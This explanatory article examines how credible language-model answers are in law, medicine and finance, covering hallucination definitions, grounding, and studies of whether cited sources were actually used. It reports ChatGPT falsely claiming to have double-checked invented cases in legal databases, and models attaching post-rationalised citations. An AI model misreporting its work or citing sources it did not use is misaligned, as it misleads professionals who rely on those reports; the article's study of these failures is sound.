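# Credibility of language model answers in specialised fields: factual grounding, transparency and interpretability

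## What makes a specialist answer credible, and how language models produce one

A large language model is a program that predicts what text is likely to follow a given piece of text. Doctors, lawyers and financial analysts put professional questions to these models, through general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini or through products built for their trade. Law, medicine and finance are specialised fields because a right answer there depends on expert knowledge and on authorities that the profession recognises. The credibility of an answer is how far it deserves belief.

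The person asking often cannot check everything in an answer. A tax lawyer with a question about shipping law can read a judgment, but may not immediately see whether a later court has overturned it. Checking properly might take as long as doing the research from scratch, in which case using the model would save no time. So the lawyer needs some reason to believe the answer without redoing the research.

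### Deserving belief and seeming to

Much of the research literature uses "credibility" to mean a quality that people perceive in a source. Rieh and Danielson use it this way in *Credibility* (2007), a review of work in communication, information science and computing. They also discuss the library scholar Patrick Wilson's older usage, in which a credible authority is one "worthy of belief". An answer can seem believable without deserving belief, or the reverse, so it helps to use "believability" for how an answer seems and "credibility" for whether it deserves belief.

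Rieh and Danielson adopt a list of four bases for judging whether a source is believable: general assumptions (friends tell the truth, salespeople may not), reports from third parties, surface features such as design and language, and first-hand experience. Chatbots do very well on surface features because their prose is fluent and in the right professional register, whatever the quality of the content. First-hand experience is a better guide, provided the user found out whether the earlier answers were right.

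Rieh and Danielson describe two habits that matter a good deal for language models. When people have no time to verify a claim, the mere presence of sources they could have checked can decide whether they believe it, so a footnote may make an answer more believable even if nobody opens it. People also tend to treat an information system as the source of what it delivers. A reader who does this judges the chatbot when they should judge the statute or clinical trial behind the answer.

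### What a novice can go on

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes the general form of this difficulty as the novice/expert problem, in which a person without expertise must decide which rival expert to believe without becoming an expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts (including credentials), signs of bias or interest, and track records.

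Experts' arguments give a novice limited help in judging who is credible. Most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still follow how a debate goes, and if one expert rebuts every point while the other rebuts none, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman admits that polish can mislead here, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) argues forcefully that a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert who lacks the debater's skills. This evidence is close to worthless for language models, because they produce a smooth reply to any objection on every topic, including those where the reply is wrong.

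Agreement counts only so far as the people agreeing are independent, which Goldman shows with a little probability theory. Let $H$ be the claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts each believing it. The evidence from both together multiplies the odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

If $Y$ is just as likely to follow $X$ when $H$ is false as when it is true, the right-hand fraction equals 1 and $Y$ adds nothing. Suppose an expert accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so that the expert's endorsement triples the odds. A second expert with the same record, working separately, raises the factor to nine, while a disciple who repeats the first expert leaves it at three. Asking a chatbot the same question twice is much like consulting the disciple. Consulting a different model may not be much better if its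 developers trained it on much the same text, since both can have learned the same mistake. Levy adds that an outsider can rarely judge independence anyway, because experts rightly rely on one another and it takes expertise to know when they do so too much.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice can score answers in a field he doesn't understand because a statement can be esoteric now and checkable by anyone later. Few people can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but on the day anyone there can see whether the prediction was right. A repair or a medical treatment can vindicate an expert in the same way.

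An individual user will find it hard to judge a language model by its track record. Magnus points out in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) that developers retrain and adjust chatbots between conversations, and that a chatbot's accuracy varies with the topic and even the wording of the question. Good answers about contract law in March are therefore weak evidence that its answers about tax in June will be good. Many professional answers also can't be checked from outside. For example, a case may settle without anyone learning whether the legal memo was right. Published error rates are an attempt to supply the track record that users can't compile themselves.

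Credentials and interests are part of a wider set of safeguards. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that a human expert's credibility rests partly on institutional safeguards such as peer review, careers that reward truthfulness, and penalties for dishonesty. A language model has no professional licence that could be revoked, and the company selling it has an obvious interest in what people believe about its accuracy.

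Levy is pessimistic about Goldman's list overall, because people can use such criteria only to extend trust they already have to new sources. The criteria therefore don't help anyone who trusts nobody or trusts the wrong people. That seems right for a layperson trying to follow a public controversy, but a professional is better off. A lawyer, for example, already has good reason to trust Supreme Court decisions and knows where to find them. If an answer cites such a decision, the lawyer's trust carries over to the answer whether or not the citation is sound, so an unsound citation leaves the lawyer worse off than no citation at all.

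### Answering from parametric knowledge

Whether a citation is sound depends heavily on how the system produced it. In training, developers run a model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions. The model stores a vast amount of information about the world in those numbers, which Marchal and colleagues call parametric knowledge. To answer a question, the model predicts the next word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word), adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete, without opening any documents.

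Language models work well for famous facts. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, give the example of the year in which the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a date that appears in countless texts. For an obscure case, the training text may hold little or nothing, and the model can then generate a realistic-sounding year by the same procedure. The two answers look alike. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models*, show the same gap in finance. Asked about the chief executive of the insurer Assicurazioni Generali, BloombergGPT, a model specialised in finance, produced the right name, Philippe Donnet, while a general model of the period produced three other names.

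Citations generated this way are especially likely to mislead. Magnus recounts the 2023 case in which a judge fined two American lawyers for submitting nonexistent judicial opinions, with invented quotations, that ChatGPT had generated. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access. Magnus concludes that a chatbot is not the kind of thing that could be an authority, because it represents only discourse and does not separately represent what the discourse is about. Whether or not one accepts this argument, the accompanying advice to look up a source before citing it is hard to fault. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly, 2024) still listed as an open problem how to get models to provide citations for answers drawn from parametric knowledge.

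### Answering from retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches for relevant documents before the model answers. The system turns the user's question into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and compares it with the embeddings of the documents in a database. Some systems use keyword search instead, or both methods. The system picks the closest documents, usually filters them and extracts the passages that seem relevant, and puts these in the prompt with the question. The model then writes its answer word by word, as it would without retrieval. Magesh and colleagues liken answering without retrieval to a closed-book setting and answering with it to an open-book one.

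Errors can enter at each step:

- The database may lack the document that settles the question, or hold an old version of it.
- Retrieval goes by likeness of wording, and a passage from the wrong state or the wrong decade can resemble the question more closely than the text that governs it.
- Extraction can keep a rule and drop the exception two paragraphs down.
- The model can misread what it gets. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the question was about the wife of Gerard I, Count of Guelders; the retrieved page was about Gerard III, and the answer gave that man's wife.
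- Parametric knowledge doesn't switch off when documents arrive. Where a special rule departs from a general one, the model has probably seen far more text about the general rule and may follow it against the passage in its prompt.

One exchange shows several of these. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a research assistant from the legal publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 decision from a federal court in Virginia, with its citation. The case is real, but Judge Wilgarten is fictional, a different judge wrote the opinion, and the decision was unpublished and not particularly notable. The system presumably retrieved the case because it matched the name "Luther", then generated an answer as if Wilgarten were real.

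LexisNexis has advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and the citation in the Wilgarten answer meets that description in the narrowest sense because it points to a real document. Magesh and colleagues use a more useful definition, in which a hallucination is a false statement or a false assertion that a source supports a statement. The Wilgarten answer is a hallucination by that definition. Wang and colleagues also count text that strays from the user's instructions, such as a story about a rabbit and a dog when the user asked for a rabbit and a wolf. Studies also differ in whether they count answers, claims or citations.

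A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know. Abstention is not hallucination, because it asserts nothing false about the subject, but a tool that abstained on every hard question would be no help. The best reply about Judge Wilgarten would have been that no such judge served, and the next best would have been to admit finding nothing.

### Why specialised fields are harder

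Professional answers depend on the rank, version and jurisdiction of their sources, whereas general knowledge usually holds everywhere and stays true for a while. A Supreme Court decision binds lower courts, unlike a textbook, and a large trial outweighs a single case report. Until 2016, American labelling for the diabetes drug metformin set its kidney limit by serum creatinine, but it now uses estimated filtration rate. International accounting standards may allow a company to put development costs on its balance sheet in circumstances where American rules would generally treat them as an expense. A passage can therefore be authentic, on topic and accurately quoted, and still be the wrong one to use. In law there may be no right passage, because judges build doctrine case by case and a new question may have no settled answer.

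Professionals often want help with subjects that few people write about, such as an unpublished district court ruling, a rare disease or a small listed company. Language models therefore have weak parametric knowledge of these subjects, and retrieval finds little text on them.

One wrong detail can also spoil an otherwise good answer. Magesh and colleagues report that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules as stating that deadlines are "jurisdictional", which means roughly that a court has no power to excuse a missed one. A Supreme Court decision on a related provision suggests the opposite. A lawyer who relied on the answer might tell a client that a claim was lost when it wasn't.

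### Three criteria

People usually offer three reassurances about a model's answer: it rests on facts and real sources, it shows what it rests on, and someone can know how the model arrived at it. One legal question is enough to show how these differ. What test do American federal courts apply to a state's abortion restrictions? For three decades it was the "undue burden" test of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. In 2022 the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and the test is now rational basis review, which is much easier for a state to pass.

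Factual grounding requires the key claims in an answer to cite sources that support them and apply to the question. Magesh and colleagues report an answer from Lexis+ AI that gave the undue burden test and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned and that does describe *Casey*, the source of the test. The answer might meet the looser standard of Kenthapadi and colleagues, which is that a reader can trace every claim to a document in a chosen collection, but a lawyer could not rely on it because the law it describes is no longer in force.

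Transparency is the disclosure of what a reader needs in order to assess an answer or the system behind it. The *Reynolds* answer is fairly transparent because it names its source and links to it, so a lawyer who follows the link and knows about *Dobbs* can find the mistake. A bare reply of "rational basis review" would be correct but would give the lawyer nothing to assess it by. Disclosure about the system is less helpful for judging a particular answer. Magnus notes that companies keep many details private, and that even a user who knew them all could not work out how likely a given output is to be true.

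Interpretability is the degree to which people can know and understand the process that produced an answer. A third reply might be "rational basis review", with a link to *Dobbs*. The answer is true, the source supports it and the link works, but the reader can't tell from the reply how the model produced it. The model may have drawn the answer from the text of *Dobbs*, or generated it from parametric knowledge and attached *Dobbs* because the two so often appear together. Marchal and colleagues want systems to give a faithful account of how they reached a conclusion, rather than a plausible explanation for an output already fixed. Such an account would not make an answer true. An engineer could trace in full how "undue burden" came out of the passage in *Reynolds*, and it would still be bad law. For the *Dobbs* reply, the difference hardly matters today, but it would if the Supreme Court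 changed the test again. A model that answers from the documents it retrieves could pick up the new decision as soon as it entered the database, while one that answers from its parameters would keep giving the old test with a link beside it.

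## Factual grounding: whether an answer is true and its sources support it

An answer is correct if it agrees with the facts, whatever it cites, and grounded if its cited sources support it. Users have to check both, because a correct answer can cite a source that doesn't support it, and an incorrect one can quote an outdated judgment word for word. Magesh and colleagues separated the two in their test of legal research tools. They thought a yes-or-no notion of hallucination was too crude for tools that should give accurate answers and base them on retrieved documents.

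### Coding a legal answer

A coder first judges whether an answer is correct, meaning factually right and relevant to the question. An answer that contains any false statement is incorrect, even if that statement has little bearing on the question. If the tool declines to answer, or gives true information that doesn't address the question, the coder records a refusal.

Coders assess groundedness only for correct answers. An answer is grounded if its key factual claims have valid references to relevant legal documents. It is misgrounded if a key claim has a citation but the source doesn't support the claim or doesn't apply. It is ungrounded if a key claim has no citation. Magesh and colleagues then combine the codes into three labels. Accurate answers are correct and grounded, hallucinated answers are incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete answers are refusals or ungrounded.

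Their worked example is the question whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The Supreme Court held in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) that it does. *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) is about the warnings police must give suspects before questioning them and has nothing to do with marriage.

| Hypothetical answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Constitution protects the right, citing *Obergefell* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
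| The Constitution protects the right, citing *Miranda* | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| The Constitution protects the right, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| There is no such right | Incorrect | Not assessed | Hallucinated |
| "I'm sorry, but I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Not assessed | Incomplete |

The answer with no citation and the answer citing *Miranda* make the same true statement about marriage. They get different labels because only the second also makes a false claim about *Miranda*. It seems right to treat the wrong citation as the worse error, because it misleads a lawyer in a way that a missing citation doesn't.

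The coders' written instructions cover some harder cases. Suppose an answer makes two claims and puts a single citation to *Obergefell* at the end. If the claims are that the Constitution protects interracial marriage and same-sex marriage, the answer is grounded, because *Obergefell* also discusses the earlier decision on interracial marriage. If one of the claims is instead about unlawfully obtained evidence, the answer is ungrounded. An answer with one uncited claim and one wrongly cited claim gets the worse label, misgrounded. When a question has a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight bound for someone's solar panels, a reply that no relevant authority turned up counts as correct.

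People can apply the scheme fairly consistently. A fourth coder, working only from the written instructions, relabelled 48 answers and reached the same final label for 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77.

Because nobody codes the groundedness of incorrect answers, the labels don't distinguish a tool that faithfully repeated a bad source from one that wrote something none of its sources contain. The first problem requires better documents, and the second requires a model that reads its sources more accurately. To find the causes, Magesh and colleagues had to compare the answers with the documents each tool had retrieved.

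### Two senses of "grounded"

Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it sticks to the documents supplied to the model, whether or not those documents are accurate or relevant. This is a weaker standard than that of Magesh and colleagues, who require support from the law that governs the question. Suppose a lawyer asks about Ohio law, the search step returns a Texas decision, and the model summarises it perfectly. A computer scientist could call the answer grounded, but Magesh and colleagues would call it misgrounded because Texas law doesn't govern the question.

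Both senses are useful. An engineer testing how well the model uses the documents it is given should measure faithfulness to those documents, so that the search engine's failures don't count against the model. A lawyer gets the search engine and the model as one product and needs to know whether the whole product works.

How often an answer supported by its sources is also true depends on the documents. Kenthapadi and colleagues consider a business that wants every reply to agree with its own files as well as be true. If an employee asks how many days of leave the company allows, the company's policy document is the authority, so an answer faithful to it will nearly always be right. A legal database, however, contains many overruled decisions, dissents and losing arguments, and a model can report one of these faithfully and still be wrong about the law.

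### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Another pair of terms comes from research on automatic summaries, which always have a source document to check against. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, define a hallucination as any part of a summary that the document doesn't support. An intrinsic hallucination distorts material in the document, and an extrinsic one adds material the document doesn't contain.

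Their example is a BBC article about the Conservative Party's choice of Zac Goldsmith to run for mayor of London, probably against Labour's Sadiq Khan. One program's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This is intrinsic, since Khan and the mayoralty both appear in the article but Khan had not held the office. Another summary renamed the candidate Nigel Goldsmith, which is extrinsic because there is no Nigel in the article. A third added that the election would take place in 2016. The article doesn't give the year, so this is also an extrinsic hallucination, and it happens to be true. (The same summary called the candidate Zac Goldwin.)

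Researchers did not agree on whether a summary may add true information that is missing from the source document. Maynez and colleagues would allow such additions when they improve the summary. The question hardly mattered in their own data, because trained annotators judged summaries of 500 articles and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations (information not in the document) were wrong. For programs of that period, absence from the document was a good proxy for falsehood. It must be a poorer proxy for current models, which can add far more knowledge from their parameters.

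An answer can also be true while contradicting its source document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998. The answer is correct, but it counts as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text. This classification makes sense for some professional work. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract needs the date written in the contract, especially if that date is wrong. Magesh and colleagues accept that faithfulness to the input would matter more for contract analysis, but say they prioritised truth about the world because they were studying legal research.

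Chatbots often answer without a source document, so the meaning of "extrinsic" has changed. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, uses it for text that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and keeps "intrinsic" for text inconsistent with the input. The year 2016 in the summary about Goldsmith is extrinsic by the older definition, but by the newer one it probably isn't a hallucination, since the date of a London election is very likely in the training data.

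### Attributable to identified sources

A more exact standard for support comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a sentence "attributable to identified sources" if it meets four conditions:

1. The system supplies, along with the sentence, one or more passages $P$ from some body of text.
2. A reader can tell what the sentence means in its context.
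3. That meaning can stand alone as a declarative sentence $s$, which a reader can understand knowing nothing except the time at which to interpret it.
4. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to $P$, $s$".

In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, for example, the system replies, "He was 25 years old." That sentence is unclear on its own, so the annotator expands it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The passage contains Harrison's birth date, 25 February 1943, and the month of release, November 1968, but not his age. A reader can work out his age from those dates, so the sentence passes.

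Annotators first read the answer without its source and decide whether they can understand it. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source because people forgive vague sentences more readily once the source makes their meaning clear. The annotators then see the source and judge whether it supports all the information in the answer. They fail an answer that changes a small detail, words something misleadingly or omits important context.

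The standard deliberately does not assess the quality of the source. An answer that accurately repeats a fraudulent clinical trial is attributable to that trial. Rashkin and colleagues intend the standard to be used alongside other measures, such as source quality. It therefore defines precisely what computer scientists mean by "grounded", but it does not test whether an answer is true.

A bigger problem for specialised fields is that their annotators could flag a source as too difficult if it required expert knowledge, and flagged items were left out of the ratings. In law and medicine, that might remove most of the interesting items. For instance, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research attributed a ruling on interest from lawyers' trust accounts to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. A panel of that court had ruled that way, but a larger bench of the court, sitting *en banc*, had overruled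 the panel. A general reader could find words in the case that seem to support the answer, so the standard's "generic hearer" has to be a lawyer here.

### Hard cases

Lexis+ AI gave *Casey*'s "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions in an answer that linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. The answer is incorrect because *Casey* has been overruled, so it counts as a hallucination under the scheme of Magesh and colleagues. It might still pass the attribution standard, because *Reynolds* describes the test. Annotators applying that standard interpret a sentence as of a stated time, so a strict one could object that an older opinion is no evidence of the law today, but an annotator who saw only the passage would probably accept it. Even a careful lawyer could miss the error, because the answer's list of citations showed *Reynolds* with a favourable mark from Shepard's, the LexisNexis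 service for checking whether a case is still good law. That mark was accurate, but it applied to *Reynolds* and not to *Casey*.

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, also sells Ask Practical Law AI, which answers from articles by the company's own lawyers. This tool also gave the undue burden test as current law. All three articles it cited discuss the reversal of *Casey*, and one has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. The answer fails every test of support, yet it gets the same label as the Lexis+ AI answer. Magesh and colleagues concede that groundedness may be a matter of degree, and that an overruled case can still help a lawyer begin a search. That is true if the lawyer knows the case is overruled, but neither answer included that fact.

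A court ruling can also make a previously wrong answer correct. In the spring of 2024, Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The coders marked the answer as a hallucination because the article it cited reported that the Fifth Circuit's appeals court had found the federal ban on possession unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024. The answer would now be broadly correct, but that version of the article would still not support it.

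Lexis+ AI's answer about the fictional Judge Wilgarten is easier to classify. Under the coding instructions, any contribution credited to the judge is a hallucination. The answer also fails the attribution standard, because someone else wrote the opinion. Kenthapadi and colleagues argue that hallucinations matter less when the question was nonsensical or had a false premise. That is reasonable for a trick question, but lawyers do misremember who wrote an opinion, and a tool that behaves like this would confirm the mistake.

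Medical guidelines can be superseded, just as legal cases can be overruled. In November 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. An answer that gives 140/90 and cites the earlier American guideline has a real source that supports it, but an American doctor who relied on it in 2018 would have been out of date. European cardiologists still define hypertension as 140/90 or above, so whether that number is right also depends on which current authority the reader follows.

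In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from what it had learned in training. A smaller model compared each claim with four European Society of Cardiology guidelines, and the researchers checked all 606 of its flags by hand (it could flag the same claim more than once). They found that 235 flags were the checking model's own mistakes. The other 371 included 284 for claims that contradicted the guidelines, 37 for claims that followed a different edition, and 50 for claims that were correct according to an outside source and that the guidelines did not directly contradict. So for nearly a quarter of the 371 flags, whether the claim was an error depended on the choice of reference.

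Masimov and colleagues distinguish these "version mismatches" from true hallucinations, but they count three of them among the genuine errors that remained in the final answers after the system tried to correct itself. Both decisions are reasonable, because a model that repeats last year's threshold hasn't invented anything, but a doctor who follows it is still wrong.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, offer a way to state such choices openly. They argue that every definition of hallucination assumes a reference world $W$, which fixes what counts as true, a view of the part of that world available to the model, and a policy $P$ for settling conflicts between sources. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the answer and $C(y)$ the atomic claims in the answer, meaning the single checkable statements it contains. A function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ gives each claim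 $c$ the value true, false or unknown. Then

$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \text{there is a } c \in C(y) \text{ with } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

For blood pressure, $W$ could be the guidelines in force on the day of the question, and $P$ could be to follow the guidelines of the country where the doctor practises. The formula leaves the choice of $W$ and $P$ open, and Liu and colleagues admit that this choice may be subjective when sources disagree. They ask only that anyone who reports a hallucination state which $W$ and $P$ they chose.

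Legal rules resolve many conflicts between rulings. Higher courts outrank lower ones, and a later decision of the same court can displace an earlier one. Lexis+ AI treated courts of different rank as equals when it answered that the Eleventh Circuit had not definitively settled what an employee must prove about causation in a claim of retaliation for taking family or medical leave. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen* for one standard and two older trial court rulings for another, but *Lapham* is the controlling decision, so the question was already settled.

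The coding scheme has no category for questions on which the law is unsettled. Liu and colleagues would mark a claim that nobody can evaluate as unknown, not as a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty through their choice of questions. For example, they ask about the law in one named circuit when the federal appeals courts disagree. If no court has decided a question, "the courts have not decided this" is a correct answer that a coder can check. A flat yes or no is best coded as incorrect, since it asserts a rule that nobody has laid down.

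An answer can sometimes be coded as a hallucination because of its citation, even when the law is too unclear to show whether the answer is true. Magesh and colleagues say only that Westlaw's statement about bankruptcy deadlines is unlikely to be true. It would still be a hallucination even if a court later agreed with it, because the paragraph it cited doesn't exist.

Omissions are the hardest case, and none of the definitions handles them well. Suppose a doctor asks how to treat strep throat in a patient who is allergic to penicillin, and the answer cites a sound guideline to say that amoxicillin is a standard treatment. The statement is true and the source supports it, but amoxicillin is a penicillin and could kill the patient. Under the formula from Liu and colleagues, the answer contains no hallucination because none of its claims is false. The attribution standard is stricter, since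 an answer that omits important context fails it, but annotators would have to notice the omission by comparing the answer with the cited passage, which might not mention allergies.

In their coding instructions, Magesh and colleagues classify an answer as "partially correct" if it contains nothing false but leaves out something relevant. They merge this category with "correct" in their analysis. They give a harmless example in which a tool is asked whether police in California must tell drivers why they have stopped them, and answers yes in general terms without mentioning the state law. Under the same rule, the amoxicillin answer would also count as accurate.

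An omission can also make a statement false. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law as making it a misdemeanour to sleep on state land without permission, and cited *Byrd v. State*. It did not mention that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck the law down in that case. The coders rightly marked this as a hallucination, because the law was no longer in effect. Whether a coder judges a statement incomplete or false will often depend on how much the coder knows about the subject.

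### How much "hallucination" should cover

LexisNexis later explained that its "100% hallucination-free" promise applied to the linked citations and did not mean "perfection". One Thomson Reuters executive seemed in an interview to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. Another, in a press release, used it for "responses that sound plausible but are completely false". Magesh and colleagues, who collected these statements, also count as hallucinations any false statement and any real citation that doesn't support the claim.

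There is a reasonable argument for using "hallucination" to mean only invented sources. Lawyers have been fined for citing invented cases, and a program can check that every link leads to a document in the database. A company can therefore keep a promise to avoid invented cases, and a customer can test it. No honest company could guarantee that a case supports a proposition, because good lawyers disagree about such questions. The wider definition also applies one alarming word to very different faults. When a junior lawyer misreads a judgment, colleagues call it a mistake. Under the wider definition, one wrong aside in a long and useful memo puts the memo in the same class as an invented statute.

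Magesh and colleagues reply that, by that standard, a tool would be "hallucination-free" even if it linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question. They also argue that a real citation that doesn't support the claim can be more dangerous than an invented one, because it is harder to catch. A lawyer can catch an invented case with a quick search, but has to read and understand a real source, work out its authority and compare it with the claim. They add that even the narrow promise may not have held, citing a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025.

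The researchers are clearly right about advertising. A lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" wants to know whether the answers are safe to use, and is unlikely to take the phrase as a statement about links. The narrower category still deserves its own name, and the researchers' coding instructions list "fabricated" sources separately.

Bang and colleagues defend a narrow definition on different grounds. They distinguish hallucination from factuality, which is agreement with the facts of the world. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the most recent Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo, the answer is wrong because the Paris games had taken place. But they don't call it a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. If a user instead supplies a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks where they took place according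 to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is true of the world, because it contradicts the document. The distinction matters because the two faults need different repairs. Teaching a model to abstain when it is unsure reduces hallucination but gives it no new knowledge, whereas retrieval can supply the missing facts.

That makes sense for a developer but much less for a doctor or lawyer. Users generally can't inspect a model's training data, and even Bang and colleagues have to use Wikipedia as a stand-in for it. They also exempt any statement that some part of the training data supports. Text from the web supports many false statements about medicine, and these can harm a patient whether or not they appeared in the training data.

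The definition of hallucination affects every published figure. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that comparing results across hallucination tests partly means comparing their definitions. LexisNexis advertised citations that were 100% free of hallucination, while Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in more than one in six of the same product's answers. The two figures need not contradict each other, because the first describes citations and the second describes answers.

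## Whether the model used the source it cites

Even a correct and grounded answer can mislead a reader about where it came from. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves a document that says the capital is Berlin. The chatbot answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The document supports the answer, but almost any language model would have answered "Berlin" without it, so the model may not have used the document.

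Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use this example to separate citation correctness, which requires only that the source support the statement, from citation faithfulness. They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The cited document is one that the system retrieved and gave to the model.
2. The document supports the statement.
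3. The document causally affected the statement.

A model post-rationalises when it produces a statement from its parametric knowledge and then attaches a document that seems to fit. It might attach document 1, which supports the statement, or document 2, which merely contains the word "Berlin". A reader who opens document 2 will see that the citation is misgrounded. But reading document 1 will not reveal that its citation was post-rationalised, because a model that had used the document would have written the same thing.

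A citation is also unfaithful if the source influenced the answer but doesn't support it. When Lexis+ AI credited a 2010 opinion to the fictional Judge Wilgarten, the retrieved case presumably shaped the answer, but it didn't support it.

Some systems rule out faithful citations by design. In some, the model writes its answer before the system searches for supporting documents, so those documents can't have influenced the answer. In others, the model sees documents before answering, but the citations come from a separate, later search. A model that writes its citations as it answers can cite what it used, but isn't guaranteed to. Its citations are still generated text and, like its written reasoning, may not reflect how it reached its answer.

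### The planting test

To find out whether a document influenced an answer, researchers change the documents and run the model again. Wallat and colleagues describe two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If someone alters the relevant facts in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or get it from another source. If someone adds irrelevant text, the citation should not move as long as the answer stays the same. The first condition is hard to test from outside, because a model that switches to its memory gives the same answer as one that never used the document. They therefore tested the second, by planting a few words from the model's own answer in a document that had not supplied them.

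An example from a later version of the test, by Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, shows how it works:

1. **Answer.** The model receives five passages and the question of who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answers Heath Ledger and cites passage 1, an article about Ledger that says so.
2. **Plant.** The researchers copy four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of passage 4. This is a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and it mentions neither Ledger nor the film.
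3. **Rerun.** The same model gets the same prompt with the doctored passage in it.
4. **Compare.** The model gives the same answer but now cites passage 4.

Passage 1 was still there and still supported the answer. Four stray words were enough to move the citation to a cartoon.

The original test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries that can be answered from Wikipedia. Wallat and colleagues planted short phrases such as "Emperor penguin" in three kinds of document. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant document that the first answer had not cited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

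Their abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". The 57% is the share of doctored documents that the model cited in the variant where planting worked best, excluding the roughly one third of answers in which the original phrase did not reappear. It is not the share of the model's ordinary citations that were post-rationalised. Command R+ could also attach several sources to the same few words, so it could cite a doctored document alongside the real source rather than in place of it.

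### Adding a control

A raw rate like this doesn't reveal how often the model would have cited the document anyway. Khan and Bhuyan dealt with this by running a control, in which the model gets the same set of passages without the planted words. They then subtract:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (about 7 billion parameters), and required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the doctored passage only in place of its original source. They counted a citation only if it was attached to the sentence that best matched the original claim.

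In their main variant, the researchers plant the words in a retrieved passage that the first answer did not cite for that claim. The control rate is zero almost by definition, because removing the words restores the original prompt. The researchers set the model to always choose the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same answer.

| Question set | Citation moved to the doctored passage | Control | Attributable rate |
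|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 claims | 0 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 claims | 0 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 claims | 0 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 claims | 0 | 2.9% |

The control matters far more in the "cited elsewhere" variant. Suppose the first sentence of an answer cites passage 2 and the second cites passage 5. The researchers plant words from the first sentence in passage 5, then look for a citation of passage 5 anywhere in the new answer. They will probably find one, because the second sentence already cited passage 5 before they planted the words.

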